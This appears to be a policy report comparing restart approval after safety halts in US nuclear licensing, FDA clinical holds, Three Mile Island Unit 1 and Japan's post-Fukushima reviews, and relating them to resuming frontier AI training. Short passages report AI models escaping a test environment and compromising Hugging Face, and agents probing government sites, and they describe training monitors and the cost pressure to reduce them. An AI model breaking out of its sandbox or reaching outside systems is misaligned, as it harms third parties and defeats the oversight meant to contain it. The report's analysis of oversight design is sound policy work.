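# Restart approval after safety shutdowns in nuclear power and clinical trials, and what it suggests for resuming frontier AI training

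## What it takes to end a safety halt

A safety halt is an order or decision to stop an activity because it may be unsafe. For decades, regulators have halted nuclear reactors and drug trials. Courts have also halted reactors, and companies sometimes halt their own work. After a halt, someone must decide whether the activity may restart, and on what evidence. That decision, the restart approval, determines how long the halt lasts and how much safer the activity is when it resumes.

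Restarting training became a practical question in AI in 2026. OpenAI halted training of its latest models twice that year over safety concerns, the second time in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

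### Reactors, drug trials and training runs

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two steps that all but the newest American plants went through, a construction permit and then an operating licence. The applicant files a safety analysis report that describes the design and site and analyses hypothetical accidents. NRC staff review it, an independent committee of reactor experts advises, and people whose interests the licence might affect can ask for a hearing. Before granting the operating licence, the Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. The phrase comes from *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* in the eCFR, the US government's online text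 of federal regulations, and the NRC kept it in its newer licensing rules, also published there. Each licence includes technical specifications, operating limits derived from the safety analysis, and breaching one can force a shutdown.

Permission to test a drug on people is easier both to get and to lose. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, files an investigational new drug application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, so a sponsor can begin without signed approval. The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. For the earliest human trials, the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds that include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness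 or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. In later trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the study's design is clearly deficient for meeting its stated objectives. A partial clinical hold stops only some of the work, such as new enrolment or higher doses.

A frontier AI training run is a large computation that produces or improves one of the most capable AI models. The runs most relevant here use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. During such a run, the model may execute code and use tools connected to other systems, so it can do damage before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk workloads for this reason. No American agency licenses these runs. To start one, a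 company needs chips, electricity, staff and its own management's approval.

### How halts end

Some halts end on a set date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an international cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. One option is a fixed term, after which the signatory states vote on whether to extend the cap. A date is easy to verify and has good precedent in earlier treaties, but reaching it doesn't show whether the danger has fallen. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare a burst of work for the day after, and anyone who wants to sway the renewal vote knows when to apply pressure. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for any condition that, once met, loosens the limit. A fixed term is a simple example, and it could serve as a stopgap while the signatories develop more nuanced conditions.

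Other halts end when the operator decides, as some reactor shutdowns do under the eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*. If equipment falls below the lowest level of performance required for safe operation, the operator must shut the reactor down, or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit, until the equipment meets that level again. The operator does not need new authorisation from the NRC each time. The NRC still has some control, because the level is part of the licence and the operator must report many such events.

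An AI company that pauses its own training is less constrained, because it also wrote the rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Such commitments can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company had promised to pause development "when necessary" without enough detail on what would trigger a pause or how it would proceed. A company that has not specified what would trigger a pause will have trouble saying what would allow work to resume.

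For more serious breaches, the same nuclear regulation does not let the operator decide when to restart. Safety limits are bounds on important process variables, and they protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. An operator that exceeds one must shut down, notify the NRC, review what happened, and record the cause and the corrective action to prevent a recurrence. It cannot resume operation until the Commission authorises it.

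A clinical hold also ends only when the regulator gives explicit permission. The sponsor submits a complete response, meaning a reply that addresses every deficiency in the FDA's hold letter, and the agency has 30 days to answer. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the drug-trial rules in the eCFR bar the sponsor from proceeding until the agency has told it that the hold is over. A new trial, by contrast, can begin if the FDA does not respond.

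A restart can require more than one approval. In Japan a utility needs approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), created in 2012 after the Fukushima accident. According to *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, an article from Japan's economy ministry (METI), an approved plant still cannot restart until local communities accept it. In practice this means the prefecture's governor must agree, though no statute requires it.

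Courts and governments can also override the regulator. A court may strike down a halt that the regulator wants to keep, or issue an injunction against a reactor that the regulator has cleared, as Japanese courts have done. A government can change the law under which the regulator works or, if a treaty imposed the halt, withdraw from the treaty. Finke would let states leave an AI agreement on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. An override moves the decision from people who reviewed the technical file to people with other responsibilities, such as protecting residents' rights or maintaining the electricity supply.

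Some halts never formally end. When every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five inactive years the agency may propose to terminate it. A drug's development can end this way without anyone having found the drug too dangerous to test.

### What to ask of a restart

Restarts differ in who decides, what the operator must show, who bears the burden of proof, how long the process takes, whether the activity can partly resume, who can challenge the decision, and what is monitored afterwards.

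The decision to end a halt may rest with one official or with a commission. At the FDA, it usually falls to the director of the division that reviews the application. The decision-maker's independence probably matters more than their rank. Until 2011, Japan's industry ministry, METI, oversaw both the organisation that promoted nuclear power and the one that regulated it. The government separated the two after Fukushima. In an AI company, the same management wants the model and judges whether training it is safe. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

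The standard for restarting ranges from a cause-specific remedy, where the operator must correct only the defects that led to the halt, to full relicensing, where the whole activity must pass a new review, often against stricter rules. The FDA's rule is close to a cause-specific remedy. A trial may resume when the sponsor corrects the deficiencies the agency cited "or otherwise satisfies the agency", which gives the FDA some discretion. Japan chose full relicensing. The NRA's 2013 requirements strengthened protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, the hazards behind the Fukushima accident, and also cover volcanic eruptions, tornadoes, forest fires and deliberate aircraft crashes. Finke identifies a difficulty with any such standard, which is that there is generally a trade-off between how fully a test captures the true level of risk and how easily it can be verified.

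A halt often shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to resume. Before a drug trial starts, the FDA has 30 days to find a reason to stop it. Once a hold is in place, the sponsor has to persuade the FDA to lift it. Sponsors disliked this when the agency drew up the procedure in the 1980s, and one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied, in its *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, that its reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. OpenAI has adopted a similar presumption for its alarms. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

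Official deadlines are a poor guide to how long a halt lasts. The FDA's 30-day review begins only when the agency receives the sponsor's complete response, and the sponsor may need far longer than that to run the animal studies or rewrite the protocol required for the response. Full relicensing can take much longer. All of Japan's nuclear plants suspended operation after the 2011 accident, and by August 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted.

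Staged resumption means restarting in steps, each allowed only after the one before it has gone well. American licensing has long had something like it for new reactors. An applicant can ask for a licence to test the plant at no more than 1 percent of full power while a hearing on the full licence is still going on. Finke imagines the cap on AI training rising gradually in the same way. Staging is attractive because each step produces evidence that nobody could gather while the activity was stopped. How useful that evidence is depends on whether the dangerous behaviour would appear at small scale. For example, a reactor at 1 percent power puts far less than the full load on its cooling systems.

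Some parties have more power to challenge a decision than others. In clinical trials, a sponsor that wants to restart can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold, and can take procedural disputes to the agency's ombudsman. Nuclear licensing gives more power to people who may oppose operation, because neighbours and others affected can seek a hearing before the regulator issues an operating licence. There is no comparable hearing when an AI company ends its own pause.

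A mistaken approval would show after the restart. The NRC oversees a plant for its whole life, and power-reactor operators that breach a safety limit must file an event report and keep the records of their review for three years. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL training in which its more capable models use tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, so it will always be tempted to cut back.

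### Restarting too early and staying shut too long

Whoever decides whether to end a halt can make two errors: restarting an activity that is still dangerous, or keeping a safe one stopped. More evidence can reduce both, but for any given amount of evidence, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The two errors also harm different people, which largely explains why the parties to a restart disagree even when they have seen the same evidence.

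If a nuclear plant restarts too early and has an accident, nearby residents suffer most, though the accident can also destroy the operator's plant. Keeping the plant shut costs money for the operator and its customers, who must get their electricity from somewhere else, and harms the climate if the replacement is fossil fuel. METI, which argues for restarts, stresses energy security. Japan met only 15.3 percent of its own energy needs in 2023 and depends on the Middle East for more than 90 percent of its crude oil. The costs of a shutdown are spread over millions of bills, while the harm from an accident can be traced to a particular place and date, so a regulator can expect far more blame for an accident than for keeping a plant shut.

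Restarting a drug trial too early can injure or kill participants, but a long hold can also hurt patients. When the FDA suspends a running trial, it expects enrolled patients to stop taking the drug unless it specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. It allows this exception because stopping a treatment can itself be dangerous. If the drug works, future patients also wait longer for it, usually without knowing it. The sponsor loses time and money, and perhaps its reputation. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), advice from the US National Institutes of Health, tells sponsors to look for risks to corporate reputation as well as risks to patients.

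An AI company that resumes training too early puts outsiders at risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Staying halted too long deprives the public of whatever good the delayed model would have done, but the company suffers first. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its competitors had not stopped. One competitor, Anthropic, said that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So the company that decides when to resume bears most of the immediate harm from waiting but only part of the harm from restarting too early, which inclines it to restart early even if everyone involved is sincere.

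An outside decision-maker would not have that bias but would still face pressure. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the letter of any condition for relaxing a limit, regardless of the condition's purpose. He also expects that others may try to keep a limit in place after safe development has become possible.

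## Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 to 1985

The Three Mile Island nuclear station, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had two reactors. On 28 March 1979 Unit 2 suffered the worst accident in American commercial nuclear history. Unit 1, which its operator, Metropolitan Edison, had shut down for refuelling six weeks earlier, was undamaged. After the accident the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut down, and expected to decide on a restart within about a year. Unit 1 did not run again until October 1985, and in the meantime the dispute moved from the plant's equipment to the honesty of the people who would run it.

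### The orders of 1979

On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut because the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely. A licensee normally gets a hearing before an enforcement order takes effect, but the NRC used an exception for cases where public health and safety require immediate action. That choice shaped the standard for restarting. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which eventually allowed the restart, an agency that suspends a licence in this way must lift the suspension once it has adequately resolved the concerns behind it. The legal test was therefore close to a cause-specific remedy, although the list of concerns kept growing in practice.

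A longer order on 9 August set out the original list. Bickwit's *TMI-1 Order* (1979), a draft that the NRC's general counsel circulated two days earlier, gives the reasoning. Both units used a Babcock & Wilcox design that was unusually sensitive to disturbances in the water supply to the steam generators. The generators held relatively little water, and a failure in the supply did not directly trigger a reactor shutdown, so much depended on how the operators reacted. Other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had the same weakness, and the NRC let one of them, Rancho Seco in California, resume operation before any hearing. Unit 1 had further problems. It stood next to a wrecked reactor, its owner's managers and engineers had a cleanup to run, and its emergency plans were deficient.

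Before restart, the company had to:

- make the emergency water supply faster and more reliable, and install an automatic reactor shutdown for when the main supply or the turbine failed;
- retrain all control-room operators, including on a simulation of the Unit 2 accident, and re-examine every one of them, after which the NRC would set examinations of its own;
- upgrade its emergency plans, set up an emergency centre for government officials and hold a test exercise;
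- separate Unit 1's waste, ventilation and fuel-handling systems from those of Unit 2;
- show that it had the management and the money to run one reactor while cleaning up the other.

On other items, such as extending emergency measures to ten miles around the site, the company had only to show reasonable progress.

The NRC assigned the hearing to a Licensing Board of one lawyer and two scientists. Pennsylvania, local residents' groups and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, took part and could cross-examine the company's witnesses. An Appeal Board later heard appeals from the Licensing Board, but the NRC's five commissioners kept the decision on restart. In March 1980 the commissioners told the Licensing Board to examine the company's management more closely, including by comparing its record of breaking NRC rules with the rest of the industry's.

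### From equipment to integrity

The Licensing Board issued its first decision, on management, in August 1981, and favoured restart with ten conditions. Shortly before, NRC staff had told the Board that they were investigating two senior operators for cheating on the NRC's licence examinations. The Board left that subject open. In October it reopened the record and appointed a special master, Gary Milhollin, to hear the evidence. The operators testified under an order that barred each from hearing the others' testimony. While Milhollin worked, the Board approved the plant's equipment, its emergency plans and its separation from Unit 2, subject to corrections.

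Cheating mattered because poor operator training had helped cause the accident, and the examinations were the NRC's main evidence that the new training had worked. In his April 1982 report, Milhollin called the company's investigation of the cheating poor, while the Board found it barely adequate. In July 1982 the Board concluded that the company had designed its training well but administered it badly, and again favoured restart. It added four conditions, including a two-year audit by outsiders, surprise inspections of classes and examinations, and routine checks of examination answers for copying.

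In May 1984 the Appeal Board held that the cheating "may be symptomatic of more extensive failures" in the training programme. The Licensing Board had relied on a panel of independent experts who had praised the programme before anyone knew about the cheating, and it had never asked them whether they still thought so. The Appeal Board sent the case back for another hearing. The panel stood by its opinion, and by then the company had 55 training staff, up from seven. In May 1985 the Licensing Board found the programme adequate. It still wanted the company to evaluate how well operators did their jobs after training, which nobody could properly do until the plant was running.

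The plant deteriorated while it stood idle. In 1981 a corrosive chemical, thiosulfate, got into the reactor's cooling water and damaged the steam generators, whose thin tubes carry the hot reactor water. The repairs used a new technique and took years. The NRC handled them in a separate proceeding, which ended in the company's favour, though one commissioner, James Asselstine, doubted that the corrosion problems were over. The hearings are therefore hard to blame for the whole delay, because for much of the period Unit 1 could not have run even with the NRC's permission.

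The most damaging discovery concerned leak tests at Unit 2 before the accident. The unit's licence limited how much water could leak from the reactor's cooling system, and operators had to test the leak rate. Harold Hartman, a former control-room operator, alleged that staff had manipulated the tests and falsified or destroyed records to hide results above the limit. The NRC referred the allegation to the Justice Department in April 1980, so the Licensing Board made its 1981 decision on management without hearing evidence about it. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six more.

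Other allegations came to light in 1983 and 1984. Some arose from a lawsuit in which Metropolitan Edison's parent, General Public Utilities (GPU), tried to make Babcock & Wilcox pay for the accident. NRC investigators found that Metropolitan Edison had made inaccurate and incomplete statements when it answered the agency's charges over the accident. The Labor Department upheld a complaint by Richard Parks, an engineer on the Unit 2 cleanup, that he had suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns. In July 1984 the NRC staff reported that if they had known of the whole pattern during the original hearing, they would probably have concluded that Metropolitan Edison did not meet the safety standard.

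They nevertheless supported restart, because Metropolitan Edison no longer ran the plant. GPU Nuclear, a new GPU subsidiary, had taken over in 1982 and had been replacing people since. It promised to keep Unit 2's former operators away from Unit 1, with one exception, and appointed three outside directors to a committee to monitor safety. It also moved its president to non-nuclear work. Eight of its twelve senior officers had joined the group after the accident.

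The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore needed a test for a company's character as well as its competence. In its 1985 order, it asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the licensee had "sufficient character" to run the plant safely and within the rules. Relevant evidence included candour, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. The commissioners were to judge a pattern of conduct rather than isolated acts, and corrective action counted in the company's favour. This test is much harder to apply than a requirement to install a shutdown system, which an inspector can check. It also does not settle whether replacing the people who misbehaved is enough to change a company's character.

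### Psychological harm

Many local residents opposed restarting the plant, whoever ran it. People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of residents, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage the neighbouring communities. In their 1979 order, the commissioners had called psychological distress "a matter of real and substantial concern" but left open whether the hearing should cover it. They later declined to take evidence on it, without agreeing on a majority opinion.

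The association sued and won in January 1982. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC had to consider psychological health under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions, but not under the Atomic Energy Act. Judge Wilkey, who disagreed on the environmental act, wrote in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the ruling amounted to "a court-imposed paralysis of nuclear power at Three Mile Island". The court at first barred the NRC from deciding on a restart until it had complied, but later lifted the injunction because the plant's technical problems made it unnecessary. The NRC began work on an assessment of residents' psychological health.

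The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. Justice Rehnquist accepted that effects on health can include psychological health, and that the harm the residents feared could really occur. But he held that the act covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. A restart would change that environment by releasing warm water and low-level radiation, and the NRC had studied those releases. The alleged harm came instead from people's perception of the risk of an accident, and a risk is by definition something that has not happened in the physical world. Those extra steps made the causal connection too remote for the act to cover the harm.

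Rehnquist also argued that agencies would need psychiatric expertise that had little to do with their work, and that they would struggle to tell psychological injury from strong disagreement with a policy. He thought such disagreements belonged in politics. The lower court had stressed how severe the harm was and how traumatic the accident had been, but he replied that neither made the harm environmental. Justice Brennan joined the opinion but added that the act does cover some psychological injuries, such as those caused by directly seeing or hearing a change in the environment.

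The ruling concerned what one statute required agencies to study, and Congress could have amended that statute. But the ruling left local opinion with little legal weight. In May 1982, majorities in three nearby counties had voted against restart in a non-binding referendum. The NRC called such votes a valuable indication of public concern, but said it had no power to decide on grounds outside the laws Congress had given it. To keep Unit 1 shut, opponents had to show that it was unsafe, and their strongest remaining evidence was the conduct of its managers.

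### The vote of May 1985

In February 1985 the commissioners cancelled hearings that the Appeal Board had ordered on the leak-rate records at both units. The NRC usually reopens a record for new evidence only if the evidence arrives in time, raises a significant safety issue and might have changed the result. The commissioners reasoned that the falsification at Unit 2 no longer mattered to Unit 1 if the people responsible were gone. To keep them away, the NRC barred Unit 2's former operators and several Unit 2 managers from responsible posts at Unit 1 unless it approved. It exempted Michael Ross, Unit 1's operations manager, because its investigators found that he had spent little time at Unit 2 and had no part in the falsification.

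The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985) reported that Governor Dick Thornburgh and both of Pennsylvania's senators had asked for a delay so that the NRC could hold more hearings on the company's competence. On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to lift the shutdown orders. The majority wrote that it had examined this company's management more extensively than any other in the agency's history. It acknowledged the cheating and the company's early reluctance to admit it, but found no persuasive evidence implicating the people then in charge. It also credited them with hiring outside evaluators and following most of their advice.

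The Licensing Board still had to decide one integrity question, which was whether GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had told the truth in a message he sent to a congressman shortly after the accident. The message said there was no evidence that anyone had recognised a pressure spike on the day of the accident as a sign of damage to the reactor core. The commissioners chose not to wait for the Board's decision. Dieckamp no longer managed the plant, and they wrote that even a finding of wrongdoing would not lead them to shut it down.

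Asselstine, the dissenter, argued that the majority could not have found a pattern of misconduct because it considered each incident separately and treated it as settled once the company had transferred the people involved. Many of them still worked for GPU, and no licence condition barred most of them from returning. The NRC's investigators had never finished their inquiry into the Unit 2 records and could not see the grand jury's evidence, so nobody could say how senior the people responsible were. He also pointed to more recent failings. NRC staff had described GPU Nuclear as the most difficult licensee they had dealt with when it came to proving that safety equipment would survive accident conditions.

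In his account, the company usually admitted a problem and fixed it only when denial threatened to delay the restart further. If he was right, the shutdown gave the NRC leverage that it would lose by approving the restart, and the company's good behaviour while shut down was weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The majority did not really answer this argument. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, replied that the NRC had taken up the flaws one by one because they had come to light at different times, and that the management changes went far beyond reshuffling individuals. The turnover in senior posts supports his claim about the management changes.

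Frederick Bernthal voted for restart but would have held further hearings. He considered the plant technically ready but thought public confidence required the NRC to answer the remaining questions. He also noticed that the case against GPU was inconsistent, because the same management ran the Oyster Creek reactor and no commissioner had seriously tried to shut that one down. Either the doubts about integrity were weaker than the critics said, or the NRC demanded more from a company that wanted to restart a reactor than from one already running it.

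The commissioners also disagreed about how to stage the restart. NRC staff had once proposed holding the plant at 25 percent of full power until its new safety committee and quality checks had been shown to work. Asselstine wanted such a hold to last at least six months, with NRC inspectors on site around the clock for at least a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that 5 percent would serve the same purpose with less danger, while the company said that 40 to 45 percent would give more useful information about the plant and its operators. The majority rejected any power limit based on doubts about the company's integrity, since it had already found the company fit. It did require a gradual increase in power, with pauses at set levels, because the equipment had been idle for six years. It also ordered closer oversight during start-up and appraisals of the company's performance after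 six and twelve months. According to *Augmented Inspection Program for TMI-1 Restart* (Dircks, 1985), the staff had approved the company's schedule by 5 June.

Critics suspected that money had influenced the vote. The commissioners denied that economics had played any part in deciding whether the safety concerns had been resolved. They did consider costs when they separately decided not to postpone the restart while opponents went to court, citing the company's estimate that each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million.

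### Appeals and restart

Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the residents' group Three Mile Island Alert and a local couple, Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, challenged the decision in the federal Third Circuit appeals court. On 7 June the court ordered the plant to stay shut while it considered the case, and on 27 August it ruled for the NRC. Judge Stapleton (1985), in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc*, described 155 days of hearings, a record of more than 100,000 pages and 155 conditions, all of which the NRC had certified as met.

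The opponents' main argument was that the NRC had to hold a hearing on the new evidence before it could allow a restart. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a hearing when the NRC amends a licence. Stapleton held that lifting the suspension did not amend the licence, because the company regained only the authority it had held before the shutdown. He also found that the commissioners had relied on later personnel changes, although they had said they relied solely on the formal hearing record. He excused this because nobody disputed that the changes had happened and the opponents had had a fair chance to argue about them.

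On the leak-rate records, the court asked only whether the NRC had abused its discretion. The opponents argued that Ross, known as a "stickler for details", must have known about the falsification at Unit 2. Stapleton called the inference permissible but not necessary, so the NRC's judgement stood. The ruling shows only that the decision was reasonable enough to survive review, and the NRC could still have been wrong about the company.

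In September the court voted ten to two against hearing a further appeal, but kept its stay for a few more days so that the opponents could go to the Supreme Court, as the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd* reported. On 2 October the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the stay in a short order, *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), and only Justice Brennan recorded that he would have kept it.

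GPU Nuclear began the staged start-up that month. Under the plan it had given the NRC in May, the reactor would take ten days from approval to pass 5 percent of full power, and at least 99 days to reach sustained operation at full power. Unit 1 ran without a serious accident until 2019, when a later owner closed it for economic reasons. That record fits the majority's judgement of the company, but such accidents are rare enough that a worse operator might well have avoided one too.

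## Japan's safety review of reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan then required every reactor to pass a new review under stricter rules before it could run again, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. The NRC, by contrast, had kept Three Mile Island Unit 1 shut because of concerns about that plant and its owner. By late 2026, 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted.

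### Why reactors without known defects needed a review

Before the accident, 54 reactors supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. They stopped at different times, not under a single order. The Hamaoka plant, southwest of Tokyo, closed at the government's request because it stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Most of the others stopped for routine inspections and did not start again. The last to stop was Tomari 3, on the northern island of Hokkaido, on 5 May 2012. That summer the government let two reactors at Ohi, in western Japan, restart under provisional safety measures, to be used until a new regulator could write permanent rules.

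The accident had discredited Japan's reactor safety rules. Fukushima Daiichi had a valid licence when the tsunami flooded its power supplies and left its operators unable to cool the fuel. Other plants were licensed under the same standards, so a licence was no longer good evidence that a plant was safe. A remedy specific to the accident's cause would also have been hard to write, because the main defect was in the requirements regulators had set for all plants.

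Japan's parliament amended the Reactor Regulation Act in June 2012, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began work that September. The amended law provided for backfitting, the application of new safety rules to plants licensed under older ones. Until then, regulators had relied largely on utilities to make such improvements voluntarily. The NRA's new requirements took effect on 8 July 2013. According to the agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025), a utility must obtain its authorisation through a "Conformity Review" before restarting a reactor. The 2012 amendment also limited reactors to 40 years of operation in principle, so the owner of an old reactor needs an extension as well.

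A reactor that has passed the review must still meet later rules. In 2019 the NRA ordered Kansai Electric Power to backfit seven reactors after a new analysis of a possible eruption of Mount Daisen, a dormant volcano. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* notes that all seven had already passed. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, says such changes are one reason restarts have been slow.

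### The steps from application to operation

A utility must get three approvals based on documents and then pass inspections. It can pursue the three approvals in parallel, but the first usually takes longest because the later ones depend on decisions made during that review.

**Permission to change the reactor installation.** The NRA first examines the site and the basic design. The utility calculates the strongest earthquake shaking it should expect at the site, called the "design basis ground motion" and measured in gal, a unit of acceleration (gravity is about 980 gal). It also estimates the largest tsunami it should expect and must show that the water would not disable safety equipment. Buildings important to safety may not stand on a fault that could move. The NRA treats a fault as active unless the utility can rule out movement in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years.

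The utility must also plan for a severe accident, one that exceeds what the plant's designers assumed and badly damages the reactor core. For example, it must show that backup power and water would be available if the normal systems failed. Boiling water reactors, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, must have a filtered vent, which releases gas from the containment structure and traps much of the radioactive material. The NRA publishes a draft of its findings and normally takes public comments for a month before it grants the permit.

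The second approval, of the construction plan, covers the detailed design. The plan's calculations must show that each pump, pipe and support can withstand the ground motion set in the permit, so an error in that ground motion affects all these calculations.

**Approval of the operating rules.** The utility submits its rules for running the plant, including operating limits, staffing, training and accident procedures. A pump truck that meets the design requirements is useless if too few trained people are on site to connect it.

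**Inspections before use.** Inspections then check whether the utility has built what the NRA approved and whether it works. Some take place before the reactor starts and others afterwards, because some equipment can only be tested while the reactor is running. When TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in early 2026, it had to interrupt the start-up to investigate the generating equipment. Commercial operation begins only after the final check. The local governments' agreement is a separate hurdle.

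### Results and waiting times

*Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body, lists the dates for every reactor. By April 2026 utilities had applied for 25 of the 33 operable reactors. The NRA had granted the first permit to 18 and refused one, and six applications were pending. Chubu Electric Power withdrew two of those six in September, which left four. The NRA counts 27 applications because it includes two reactors still under construction.

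Of the 18 reactors with a permit, 15 had returned to operation, most recently Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in April 2026. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey updated in October, still gives a total of 15. In September the NRA counted only 11 reactors in operation, since restarted reactors also stop for inspections.

JAIF's dates give a median wait of about three and a half years between application and permit, but the range is very wide:

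| Reactor | Application | Permit | Wait | Commercial operation resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 1 | March 2015 | April 2016 | 1 year 1 month | August 2023 |
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | September 2014 | 1 year 2 months | September 2015 |
| Genkai 3 | July 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 6 months | May 2018 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | December 2017 | 4 years 3 months | April 2026 |
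| Shimane 2 | December 2013 | September 2021 | 7 years 9 months | January 2025 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | July 2025 | 12 years | not yet |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | refused November 2024 | 9 years | – |

Sendai 1, in the far southwest, was the first reactor to complete the process, taking 26 months. Kyushu Electric Power applied on the day the new rules took effect. In 2014 the NRA moved Sendai to the front of the queue after the company agreed to design for stronger shaking than it had first proposed. The NRA approved the construction plan in March 2015 and the operating rules in May, and the reactor restarted in August.

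Hokkaido Electric Power applied for a permit for Tomari 3 on the same day as Kyushu Electric, but did not receive it until 30 July 2025. The reactor was Japan's newest, having entered service in 2009, but a dispute over whether a fault within the site was active caused much of the delay. The NRA said in 2019 that it could not rule out an active fault, and accepted that the fault was not active only in 2021, after further surveys. In 2026 the company was still aiming to restart the reactor as early as possible in 2027. Its two older reactors at Tomari, for which it had applied on the same day, did not yet have a permit.

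How long a permit took also depended on reactor type. Among reactors that received one, it took more than four years for all five boiling water reactors and less than four for 12 of the 13 pressurised water reactors, the other main type. The NRA had to examine more changes to the boiling water reactors because these reactors resemble the ones that failed at Fukushima Daiichi.

The permit is often not the main obstacle to restarting a reactor. Takahama 1 got its permit faster than Sendai 1 but took more than seven years after that to return to service. Japan Atomic Power has had a permit for its Tokai 2 reactor since 2018. In October 2026 it postponed completion of safety works there from December 2026 to February 2029, according to the Japanese news report *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Inspections in 2023 had found gaps in the concrete foundations of the plant's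 seawall, and the company had to change the seawall's design, so a quicker permit would not have prevented the delay.

### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

Japan Atomic Power also owns Tsuruga 2, the only reactor the NRA has refused. A fault runs through the site, and a zone of fractured rock passes directly beneath the reactor building. If the two are connected and the fault is active, the ground under the reactor could shift in an earthquake. Stronger supports might protect the reactor from shaking, but they would not solve the problem of shifting ground.

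The review became a dispute about the company's evidence as well as the geology. In 2020 the NRA found that the company had changed earlier descriptions of borehole rock samples in its documents. Reviewers could see the changes because they had the older versions. The NRA suspended the review twice over the reliability of the data, then let the company submit a corrected application in 2023.

On 13 November 2024 the NRA refused the permit because, according to its national report, the company had not ruled out continuity between the fault and the fractured rock under the building. The altered records were not the legal ground. The company bore the whole burden of uncertainty, since the NRA did not have to prove that the two were connected or that an earthquake was likely. This standard is hard to meet for questions about ancient ground movement, because some of the evidence may have eroded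 or lie beneath the plant. It is easier to defend because no repair could make the reactor safe if the company were wrong.

A refusal does not close a reactor permanently. JAIF still lists Tsuruga 2 as operable, and the company can apply again with new evidence.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA was much less successful at detecting false data at Hamaoka. Chubu Electric applied for review of unit 4 in 2014 and unit 3 in 2015. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted the company's figure of 1,200 gal for the strongest shaking expected at the site, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). The company had selected its data to produce results that supported this figure.

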